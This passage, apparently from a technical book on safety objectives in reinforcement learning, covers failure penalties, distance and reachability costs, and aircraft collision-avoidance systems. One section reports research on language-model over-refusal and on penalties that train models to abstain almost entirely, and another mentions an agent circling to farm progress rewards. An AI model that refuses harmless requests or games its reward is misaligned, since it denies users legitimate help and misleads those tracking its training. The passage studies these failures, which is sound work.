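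The program can also learn the penalty. In the practical version of the Minmax penalty, the penalty starts at zero and grows with the range of the program's value estimates. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that this rule gave a good balance between failures and learning time in the lava world. Without slips, a fairly small penalty was enough to minimize failures. As they raised the slip probability to 0.5, the program learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Failures still increased, because the robot started next to the lava.

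Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the rule on a simulated robot that crosses a field of hazards, where each collision ended the episode. The learned penalty led to a much lower failure rate than a fixed penalty of 1. The robot also earned less reward, and the researchers describe its behaviour as very risk-averse. Both gradual and learned penalties start too small to prevent failures, so they suit simulators better than machines that train in the real world.

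### Excessive caution in language models

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, a problem called *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A large penalty can directly cause some over-refusal, because it lowers the indifference point and makes refusal the best strategy even when the chance of harm is small.

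Over-refusal can also come from the way a network generalises. Harmful training requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate this wording with refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines why over-refusal persists even when the training data pair helpful answers with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples change the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up. When the model then receives a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, the combined change favours refusal over a helpful answer.

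To counter this, Chen and colleagues remove the part of each lookalike's update that lies along these shared directions. They also train the network to represent harmful requests and harmless lookalikes differently. The combined method improved over-refusal results by up to 14% compared with the next-best method while preserving safety.

A model can be safe without over-refusing. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. This rate was almost uncorrelated with how often the models complied with harmful prompts (−0.03), although 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

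Penalties for wrong answers can even train a model to abstain from almost everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied training with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only above 82% confidence. A model that answers almost everything with 60% accuracy loses 1.2 points per answer on average, so training makes it less willing to answer. Because the same parameters affect many questions, it also becomes less willing to answer those it would get right 90% of the time.

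Training may not correct a model that is learning not to answer. If the model answers with probability a, each adjustment is proportional to a(1 − a), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that pull. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.2 towards 0, so training appears to be going well.

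A common training method can also cancel the designer's choice of penalty. It samples several responses to each question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If one response gives an answer and the rest abstain, the rescaled reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 82% to 50%.

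Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. To fix the problem, they made the model always give an answer and a confidence level, and rewarded both correctness and accurate confidence. A separate program then withheld answers whose confidence was below the threshold. This increased the number of questions answered and made both the answers and the stated confidence more accurate.

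### Safe-completions

OpenAI has replaced refusal training with a reward that limits the penalty for a bad answer. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the request's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the prompt was blunter.

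The new method scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

r = h × s.

An answer with a severe violation gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it isn't helpful. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests safe alternatives can get more. Because the lowest possible reward is 0, one terrible answer can't dominate training as it might with a penalty of 1,000.

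The limit also weakens the incentive to avoid rare disasters. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is a severe violation, while a cautious partial answer reliably earns 0.7. The full answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 30%. If the only safe alternative is a refusal worth 0.3, that threshold rises to 70%. The method therefore depends on safe alternatives that earn a high reward. It also can't penalise a catastrophic answer more than any other answer with a safety score of 0.

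Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It was about as safe overall on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale.

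Human reviewers compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its failures were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

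A later test found that leading models still had trouble with this balance. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from several developers on 115 tasks, each written in harmless, dual-use and malicious versions. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. Malicious requests lower these figures because they allow little useful help, but the average for dual-use requests was only 0.48.

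On dual-use requests, models lost most of their score to unsafe answers rather than excessive caution. When a model answered both the harmless and dual-use versions safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. Small changes in wording could make a safe answer unsafe. Answering in general terms did not reliably help, because the answer could still reveal a useful weakness or strategy. Uppaal and colleagues found that models were much less likely to answer unsafely when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it.

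## Distance to danger as a safety measure

A failure penalty has no effect on a learning program until the machine fails, and a machine with a good controller rarely fails. If a car crashes on one drive in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, and many more to find out whether a new version crashes less often. Close approaches happen on almost every drive. A penalty based on distance to danger measures each one, so the program can learn from them before a crash.

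Road safety analysts study near misses for similar reasons. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains that crashes are rare and random, that crash reports contain little about how the people involved behaved, and that a method based on crashes can only respond after harm has occurred. Analysts picture traffic events as a pyramid, with a few fatal crashes at the top, then crashes that cause injuries, then crashes that damage only property, and far more near misses further down.

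The highway-merging study *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a distance cost for the same reason. Its run-time check blocks any action whose cost is above a limit. The limit is the drive's remaining safety budget divided by the number of steps left, and it tightens in dense or fast-changing traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, the check cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

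In the study, cars with the check crashed less often but drove closer to other vehicles or the road edge. Their score for near-unsafe approaches improved, falling by 70% to 98% depending on the task, but their average minimum distance also fell, by 17% to 36%. A designer who ranked the two controllers by average minimum distance would have chosen the one that crashed about twelve times as often. The average can mislead because a car may keep a wide gap on most drives and hit something on a few.

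### Speed and direction

A cost based on distance alone is the same for two cars that are each 20 metres from a pedestrian standing in the road, even if only one can stop in time. Suppose both drivers brake at 8 m/s² and neither can steer around the pedestrian. A car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop. At 5 m/s that is 1.6 metres, so the first car stops in time. At 20 m/s it is 25 metres, so the second car is already in an unviable state and will hit the pedestrian at about 9 m/s.

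Starting the cost further out doesn't solve the problem, because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. A cost that starts 10 metres from the pedestrian comes too late for any car going faster than 12.6 m/s. One that starts at 80 metres is early enough for a car at 35 m/s, but it also applies to slow cars that are in no danger of hitting the pedestrian.

Traffic engineers use measures that account for speed, such as time to collision. *HERMES* (2026), a study on predicting conflicts at junctions, describes two others. *Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. The *deceleration rate to avoid a crash* is the minimum braking needed to prevent the collision.

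In the example, the slow car has a time to collision of 4 seconds and the fast car has 1 second, so this measure puts them in the right order. But no single threshold marks the last chance to brake at every speed. That moment comes when the time to collision is v/(2 × 8):

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to collision at the last chance to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.3 s |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 0.6 s |
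| 20 m/s | 25 m | 1.25 s |
| 35 m/s | 77 m | 2.2 s |

A threshold of 1.25 seconds is right at 20 m/s, needlessly early at 5 m/s and too late at 35 m/s. The deceleration rate works better. The slow car needs only 0.6 m/s² to avoid the pedestrian, while the fast car needs 10 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. For a car that can only brake in a straight line, comparing the required braking with the available braking correctly determines whether it can avoid a collision. However, the designer has to know how hard the car can brake, which depends on the tyres and the road.

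Distance measures also don't account for direction. In *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*, Lu and Tian (2026) describe a drone that plans its flight from a single depth image. They considered limiting its speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle, but that obstacle is often the ground rather than something in the drone's path. Such drones also avoid obstacles more by swerving than by braking. Lu and Tian therefore limit the speed according to how sharply the planned path turns. For example, a drone that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² is limited to 4 m/s on a curve with a radius of 4 metres.

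### What the machine might hit

A household robot can reasonably pass within half a metre of a rubbish bin, but the same gap would be alarming if it were passing a baby. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, by Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), tests whether robots make this distinction. The researchers built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios in which they swapped 18 obstacles at the same spot. Six were living things, six fragile objects such as a vase, and six robust objects such as a cardboard box. A robot scored 1 if it was always most cautious near living things and least cautious near robust objects, and −1 if it always did the reverse. Caution meant keeping further away and moving more slowly and smoothly for a given distance.

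The results depended on how the robot turned what it saw into movement. Models that output movements directly scored between −0.60 and −0.26, though these figures rest on few comparisons. Of their runs that reached the goal, only 41% to 58% avoided collisions. Models that picked the robot's next position from points marked on an image scored close to zero. Models that wrote a short program with an explicit clearance and speed for each obstacle scored highest, at 0.17 to 0.49.

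One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, evidently had the relevant knowledge. When Bae and colleagues asked it only for a suitable clearance and speed, its numbers followed the expected order almost perfectly (0.98). They followed it much less closely (0.45) when the model had to write the whole program. Each program also set a slower speed for a zone around the obstacle, but the required clearance kept the robot outside that zone in every task, so the robot never slowed down. When the researchers had the model set the clearance before the size of the zone, the slower speed took effect in 59% of tasks, and the score for actual movement rose from 0.38 to 0.58.

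A signed distance also doesn't measure the speed of an impact. It is zero whether a robot touches a wall at walking pace or a car hits one at motorway speed. Designers can't recover severity from the distance, but they can add it separately, as Abouelazm and colleagues recommend for collision penalties.

### Adding up proximity costs

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the penalties from every step, so a collision can result in a smaller total penalty than a careful trip. Suppose a robot has to get past some shelves, with a penalty of 1 for each step in collision and 0.1 for each step close to a shelf. The careful route takes 100 steps close to the shelves, for a total of 10. Another route hits a shelf on one step and stays in open space for the rest, for a total of 1. The optimal controller takes the route with the collision.

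Raising the collision penalty above 10 would fix the problem on this route, but a route with 1,000 steps near the shelves would need a penalty above 100. The delivery robot at the loading dock had the same problem when enough small penalties added up to more than the penalty for falling off, but here the small penalties come from a term the designer added for safety.

Summing the proximity penalty over steps also encourages the robot to hurry. If it passes a child at half the speed, it spends twice as many steps nearby and accumulates twice the penalty. A larger penalty per step strengthens this incentive. The designer can counter it by making the penalty depend on speed as well as distance, as long as halving the speed at least halves the penalty per step.

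Averaging the cost over a path doesn't help much because, as Lu and Tian point out, the harmless moments dilute the most dangerous one. Their program improves a planned path by making small corrections that reduce its cost. If the path runs through an obstacle, points on the far side produce corrections that pull the path further in. High costs around obstacles can also close off gaps between them that are wide enough for the drone.

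One solution is to score a path by its worst moment. The careful route past the shelves then costs 0.1 and the collision costs 1, however long either route is. An exact maximum provides a learning signal from only one step, so designers often use a smooth version. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) use

C = (1/κ) ln[ (e^(κc₁) + e^(κc₂) + … + e^(κc_T)) / T ],

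where c₁ to c_T are the costs of the T steps and κ controls how strongly the worst steps dominate. With their value of κ = 20 and 100 steps, the careful route past the shelves scores 0.10 and the collision scores 0.77.

Tan and colleagues tested how well each kind of score separates simulated drone flights that hit an obstacle from flights that don't. They used a measure that equals 1 if every collision scores worse than every safe flight and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. The summed cost reached only 0.697, so a randomly chosen safe flight scored worse than a randomly chosen collision about 30% of the time. The smooth maximum reached 0.998 and the exact maximum 1.000. The exact maximum's perfect result is true by definition, because the cost of a step always rises as the gap shrinks and a collision is defined as a gap below zero, so the main finding is the low figure for the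 summed cost.

Choosing a sensible limit for a summed cost is also hard. Tan and colleagues trained drones with an existing method that keeps the total below a set limit. With a limit of 5, the drones reached their goal on only 10% of flights. With a limit of 40, they reached it on 98% but passed through an obstacle on 93%. The cost function helps to explain why. A step inside an obstacle adds between 1 and 2 to the total, so a limit of 40 allows at least 20 such steps. A step half a metre from an obstacle adds about 0.14, so the drone reaches a limit of 5 after about 37 such steps, or just over a second of flight.

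With the smooth maximum and a penalty weight that adjusted itself during training, the drones reached the goal on every flight and hit an obstacle on 0.44%. A summed cost can also work. An earlier method that used one, with a fixed weight, reached the goal every time without a collision and kept much wider gaps, although its flights were less efficient. When the researchers increased the number of obstacles from four to eight and placed them closer together, the earlier method reached the goal on 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the new method. Neither method was safe in this test, because some drones trained with each flew well inside obstacles.

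### Limiting the cost of a collision

A measure of danger that keeps growing as the machine goes deeper into an obstacle causes a different problem. In a simulator, a drone can fly half a metre into a pillar, and the program would learn that this is much worse than touching the surface, even though a real drone breaks in both cases. The deep violations can also dominate training in the same way as large failure penalties.

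Tan and colleagues use a cost that is almost zero far from an obstacle, rises to 1 at its surface and never exceeds 2 inside it. When they used a cost with no upper limit instead, the penalty weight kept rising throughout training, because each deep collision raised it a lot and safe flights barely lowered it. With the limited cost, the increases and decreases were similar in size and the weight settled.

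Lu and Tian go further by treating every collision as equally bad. If a planned path hits something, their program penalises only the last point before the first impact, so the correction always pulls the path back the way it came. When the program learns to choose between several planned paths, it also adds a large constant to the cost of any that collide, which ranks them behind all the collision-free paths, much like the strict priority for safety discussed earlier. If every path collides, the program picks the one with the lowest cost.

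The two designs ignore depth for good reasons, but depth is not the same as severity. A designer can limit the penalty for depth and still penalize hitting a person more than hitting a pillar, or a fast collision more than a slow one.

### The worst distance over the whole future

A smooth maximum scores the path that a machine actually takes. To tell whether the car 20 metres from the pedestrian is still safe, the designer also needs to know what the best possible controller could do from there. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, named after the type of equation that describes it in continuous time, answers this question. Let d(s) be the signed distance to the failure set. The reachability value is

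V(s) = the largest value, over all controllers, of the smallest d along the path from s.

Let V be the largest minimum signed distance to the failure set that any controller can achieve along a path from a given state. If V is positive, some controller stays out of the failure set forever, so the state is in the viability kernel, whereas if V is negative, every controller fails.

For the slow car, the best controller brakes at once and stops 18.4 metres short of the pedestrian, so V is 18.4. The fast car would need another 5 metres to stop, so its V is −5. At 20 metres, the boundary of the kernel is 17.9 m/s, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time.

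Like the ordinary value function, the reachability value obeys a recursive rule:

V(s) = min{ d(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

The rule takes the minimum of the distances over time instead of adding them up. A hundred steps at one metre therefore have the same value as a single step at that distance, and safe driving later cannot make up for a collision now. When there are disturbances such as wind, the rule assumes the worst ones that the model allows.

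This rule is awkward for learning programs, because repeatedly applying it to a poor estimate need not lead to the right answer. The usual remedy is to bring back a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)d(s) + γ min{ d(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

Repeated updates now converge, but the value is partly an average of distances along the way, and a low discount factor can hide a coming crash. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.9, the fast car has a value of about +8.3, so it appears safe although it can't stop in time. With γ = 0.99, its value is −2.9, which correctly marks it as unviable.

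Reachability describes only safety. A controller that only maximised V would stay as far as possible from every hazard. Designers therefore combine V with a task reward, through either a cost or a safety filter.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. They add a second kind of failure to the signed distance, because a car can miss the obstacle and still spin out of control. They learned V from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers. The resulting unsafe region stretched further ahead of the obstacle as the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s. Simple physics predicts this, since at that level of grip a car needs about 17 metres to stop from the lower speed and 38 metres from the higher one.

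The car's controller receives no penalty in states where V indicates that failure is avoidable. In other states, the penalty rises with the expected violation, up to a maximum of 1. The program still adds up the penalties of all steps, but the total no longer favours a collision over a long careful trip, because no step of the careful trip is penalised.

Jiang and colleagues compared this cost with one based on the current distance and stability alone. In simulation, neither version hit the obstacle, but the version with reachability always completed the manoeuvre, while the other completed it 70% of the time. A run was complete if the car reached a point beyond the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far sideways. The figures are averages over ten training runs. If each training run counts as one observation, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.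 The experiment suggests that looking ahead helps the car recover after a swerve, but it can't show that looking ahead prevents collisions, because neither version had any.

They also drove a real car at about 15 m/s on a low-grip test track. The reachability controller passed the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner, and used less than half the steering angle. This was one comparison with a different kind of controller, so the reachability value may not account for the whole improvement.

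### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which measures how close danger is. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one becomes a threat, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It backs up air traffic control and gives advice without flying the plane. Its successor, ACAS X, does the same job by minimising an explicit penalty, so the two systems allow an unusually direct comparison between distance thresholds and a failure penalty.

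TCAS II measures danger mainly by time. As Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) explain in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, it divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. The result, *tau*, is the aviation version of time to collision. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. The system does a similar calculation for altitude, and issues an instruction if the horizontal gap might vanish within a threshold time while the vertical gap is too small. The thresholds depend mostly on the aircraft's altitude.

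Tau alone can make a dangerous situation look safe. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a tau of three minutes, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore uses a modified tau, which allows for the possibility that the other aircraft may accelerate towards its own and is always shorter than the simple tau.

To choose an instruction, TCAS II projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds. Pilots don't always respond as assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot obeyed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb. The other pilot was descending as TCAS had instructed, and the system did not reverse that instruction. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) recount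 the accident in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* and argue that making the system more robust requires a different basic design.

ACAS X treats an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process, with probabilities for how the aircraft and pilots will behave. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and an instruction to the pilot carries a small one, with further penalties for reversing or strengthening an instruction. A computer works out the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state and stores the results in a table, which the onboard system checks once a second.

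The ratio of the two main penalties sets the level of risk at which the system issues an instruction. If the penalty for a near mid-air collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an instruction, an instruction is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. When the other aircraft is so close that no instruction can help, silence is better because an instruction would add its own penalty without reducing the risk. In a simplified version of ACAS X described in the 2012 article, the best action is not to alert when two level aircraft are less than five seconds from a potential collision, presumably because the pilot would respond too late.

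The developers set the costs by trial and adjustment rather than deriving them from the value of a life. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months, with millions of encounters simulated and the results compared with TCAS each time. The first three rounds produced fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt normal flying the most. The developers then raised the cost of any alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the disruptive instructions with milder ones, such as levelling off.

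ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, which are defined by distance as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Most of these events would not be collisions, but they are common enough to count in simulations. The penalty applies once per event, so it doesn't build up over a long flight near other traffic as a summed proximity penalty would. However, it changes abruptly at the threshold, so a pass at 490 feet horizontally can be penalized as much as a collision, while one at 510 feet isn't penalized at all.

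Developers measure safety by the *risk ratio*, the chance of a near mid-air collision when the system is in use divided by the chance without it. Holland and colleagues report a ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Each system itself caused about half of the near collisions that remained when it was in use. In simulations of real encounters, ACAS X also issued 50% fewer alerts than TCAS according to the detailed results (the paper's abstract gives 59%), and 28% fewer disruptive alerts.

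Risk ratios depend heavily on the assumptions behind them, so only comparisons that use the same encounters and pilot behaviour are informative. In a 2009 report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters with TCAS II version 7.1 and found a risk ratio of 1.59% when both aircraft followed their instructions. That is close to the overall figure for ACAS X in the later study, and a reader who compared the two figures directly could conclude that ACAS X had achieved little.

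EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) later found a smaller benefit. It tested the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS II, using simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed their instructions, the new system was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II version 7.1. When one pilot did not, as at Überlingen, it was about 47% safer. The new system also issued about 60% fewer instructions.

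TCAS II was slightly more effective than the new system between 5,000 and 13,500 feet if both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The new system also gave instructions in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The missing instructions were all in encounters where the aircraft approached each other very slowly. In its simulations, EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from these missing instructions, even though they look like a serious fault when judged by distance alone. It recommended the new system for European use, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since drawn up rules that would allow aircraft to carry either system.

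Besides penalizing collisions, ACAS X has a better model of uncertain pilot behavior and imperfect sensors than TCAS does, and this model probably accounts for much of its advantage when a pilot ignores an instruction. The penalties matter most for the number of alerts. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in American data occurred during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were passing with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. An objective that penalizes both alerts and collisions can weigh those interruptions against the collisions prevented, which a threshold can't do.

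### How well near misses predict crashes

A distance-based objective improves safety only if fewer close approaches also mean fewer crashes. The evidence from road traffic is mixed. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating the actual risk of a crash. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Researchers agree that very low values are dangerous, but they don't agree on a threshold above those values. The strength of the link between near misses and crashes also varies with the place, the threshold and the study design.

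Some of this disagreement probably comes from using the same threshold at different speeds. A driver one second from a collision can still stop easily at 5 m/s, but at 20 m/s it is already too late to stop. A junction with slow traffic could therefore record many more encounters below the threshold than a fast road and still have fewer serious crashes.

To estimate crash numbers from near misses, researchers often use *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics for predicting events more extreme than any in the data. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 encounters a year with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, 100 below 1 second and 10 below half a second. Extending the pattern to zero seconds gives one crash a year. But if drivers react much more strongly in the last half second, the same counts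 might come with only one crash in ten years.

The method has had some success. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes an early study of lane changes on motorways, which confirmed that crashes could be estimated from near misses but had a relatively high prediction error. *Simulating the Unseen* argues that the method depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond the data, which are hard to check.

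These studies mostly observe human drivers, who aren't trying to achieve a good score. A controller trained to minimise a near-miss measure may lower it without reducing the danger. Time to collision allows this because it is infinite whenever two vehicles travel at the same speed. A car two metres behind a lorry therefore incurs no penalty when both are travelling at 30 m/s. If the lorry brakes hard and the car brakes equally hard a tenth of a second later, the car needs three metres to avoid a collision and has only two.

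## Distance to the goal as an objective

A designer can also score a machine by its distance from the goal. A learning program can use this score to work out which way to go long before it first reaches the goal. But like distance to a hazard, the score doesn't measure speed, so a car passing its destination at 100 km/h with no brakes scores the same as one parked there.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at the edge of a loading dock, and the customer is on the ground 3 metres away. At each step, the robot loses 1 point for every metre between it and the customer. The only ramp is further along the dock, so the safe route takes the robot 13 metres from the customer before bringing it back. At one metre per step, the robot loses 163 points on this route. If it drives off the edge, it breaks 2 metres from the customer and loses 2 points per step from then on. Over 50 steps, it loses 100 points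 by falling, so the optimal controller drives off the edge. Over 100 steps, it loses 200, so the optimal controller takes the ramp. If the designer ends the episode at the crash, the robot loses only 2 points by falling, and a failure penalty would have to exceed 161 points to prevent the fall.

### The satellite experiment

Massiani and colleagues measured how much rewarding nearness to the goal can raise the threshold penalty. Their simulated satellite has a weak thruster and moves towards or away from a planet. It fails if its height drops to 1 (a crash) or reaches 15 (out of radio range). The task is to come to rest at height 10, where the forces balance. They divided height and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 states and computed the value of every state, using one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6. They looked for the smallest whole-number penalty that made every unsafe state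 worth less than every viable one.

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point for being at rest at height 10 | any above 0 |
| 1 point for being within 1 unit of height 10, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 point for a speed of 2 or more, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward is given only for success. A satellite that is certain to fail can never receive it, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make avoiding failure optimal. The optimal controller would avoid failure even without a penalty, because the satellite can reach the target from every viable state.

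The second reward also gives points to satellites that are about to fail. A satellite that passes height 10 moving outwards at more than about 3 units per second can't stop before height 15, even at full thrust, but it still gets points on the way. At a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty nine steps away keeps only 1% of its value, so 111 points shrink to about 1.1. This probably explains why the penalty has to be a hundred times larger than a reward of 1 point.

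The third reward penalizes satellites that are still safe. A fast-moving satellite near the edge of the viability kernel has to fire its thruster hard to avoid failure, and loses up to 2 points per step while it does. Some viable states are therefore worth less than −4. A satellite that can't avoid failure can switch off its thruster and incur no fuel penalty. The figure of 136 reflects both the fuel and speed penalties, so it doesn't show how much the speed penalty alone would raise the threshold.

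As with the shelf robot, rewarding the satellite in unsafe states or penalising it in viable ones can raise the threshold. A proximity measure often does both. It favours unsafe states near the goal and, if it is defined as negative distance, also penalises every safe state far from the goal. This problem is hard to see in the value function, because in both of the satellite's shaped versions the highest values were still around the correct target.

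Under the same rule, the designer can repair the objective by giving the nearness reward only when the satellite is slow enough to stop. All of the reward then falls inside the kernel, so any penalty above zero is enough again. The designer doesn't need to know the exact edge of the kernel, since a cautious estimate of a safe speed would do.

### A collision penalty that shrinks near the goal

Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, combined goal distance and collisions in a different way. They trained a seven-jointed robot arm to reach a target among ten floating spheres, using the reward

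R = −λd + μ(cos σ − 1).

Here d is the distance from the arm's hand to the target, and λ is 2 during a collision and 1 otherwise. The second term, with μ = 1.01, rewards the hand for moving in a recommended direction, and σ is the angle between that direction and the actual movement. Some versions of the arm had no direction term, leaving R = −λd.

In those versions, a collision adds a penalty of d points per step, which is 0.5 points when the hand is half a metre from the target, 0.05 points at 5 centimetres and nothing at the target. Touching a sphere 10 centimetres from the target therefore carries the same total penalty as hovering 20 centimetres away without touching anything. If the direct route scrapes a sphere for five steps at 10 centimetres from the target, the collisions add 0.5 points. A detour that takes five more steps at an average of 20 centimetres adds 1 point, so the optimal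 controller scrapes the sphere.

The direction term doesn't shrink as the hand nears the target. The penalty for moving exactly opposite to the recommended direction is about 2 points per step at any distance from the target. The recommended direction combines a pull towards the target, which weakens as the hand approaches, with a push away from the nearest obstacle, which strengthens as the hand gets closer to it. If the hand is 10 centimetres from both, the push is 25 times as strong as the pull.

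Ikeshima and colleagues ran 100 simulated tests of each version of the arm. Some versions received only the distance from the hand to the nearest obstacle, while others also received the distance from four points along the arm.

| Distance measured at | Direction term | Reached target without collision | Collisions per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | no | 62% | 6.2 |
| Hand | yes | 75% | 6.8 |
| Hand and arm | no | 56% | 9.8 |
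| Hand and arm | yes | 78% | 3.5 |

The direction term helped in simulation, although it did not reduce collisions for the arm with measurements only at the hand. It did not help on a real arm with two fixed obstacles. With measurements only at the hand, the arm succeeded in six of ten tests without the direction term and four of ten with it. With measurements along the arm, it succeeded in seven of ten with or without the term. These samples are too small to show that the term has no benefit, and some collisions happened because the camera could not see behind the obstacles.

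The experiment provides little evidence about whether the shrinking penalty caused collisions. The simulator placed every target a minimum distance from the spheres, so the hand rarely had to pass an obstacle where the penalty was smallest. The results also don't separate collisions near the target from those farther away. A designer could avoid the shrinking penalty by subtracting a fixed amount for each step in collision, as Hao did with the arm and pillars.

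This reward also lacks a bonus for arriving, and in the simulator each arrival produces a new target, usually further away. On its own, the distance term therefore favours hovering just short of the target forever. The trained arms nevertheless reached their targets in 78% to 96% of simulated tests, so they evidently had not learned to hover.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers usually add a nearness reward to help a controller learn, without meaning to change the task. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues audited used extra rewards of this kind. These rewards can teach the wrong behavior. One program learning to ride a bicycle to a destination rode in circles to collect its reward for progress repeatedly. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of reward shaping leaves the optimal controllers unchanged.

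The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The machine gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over a run of N steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once, equally discounted, with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

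total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

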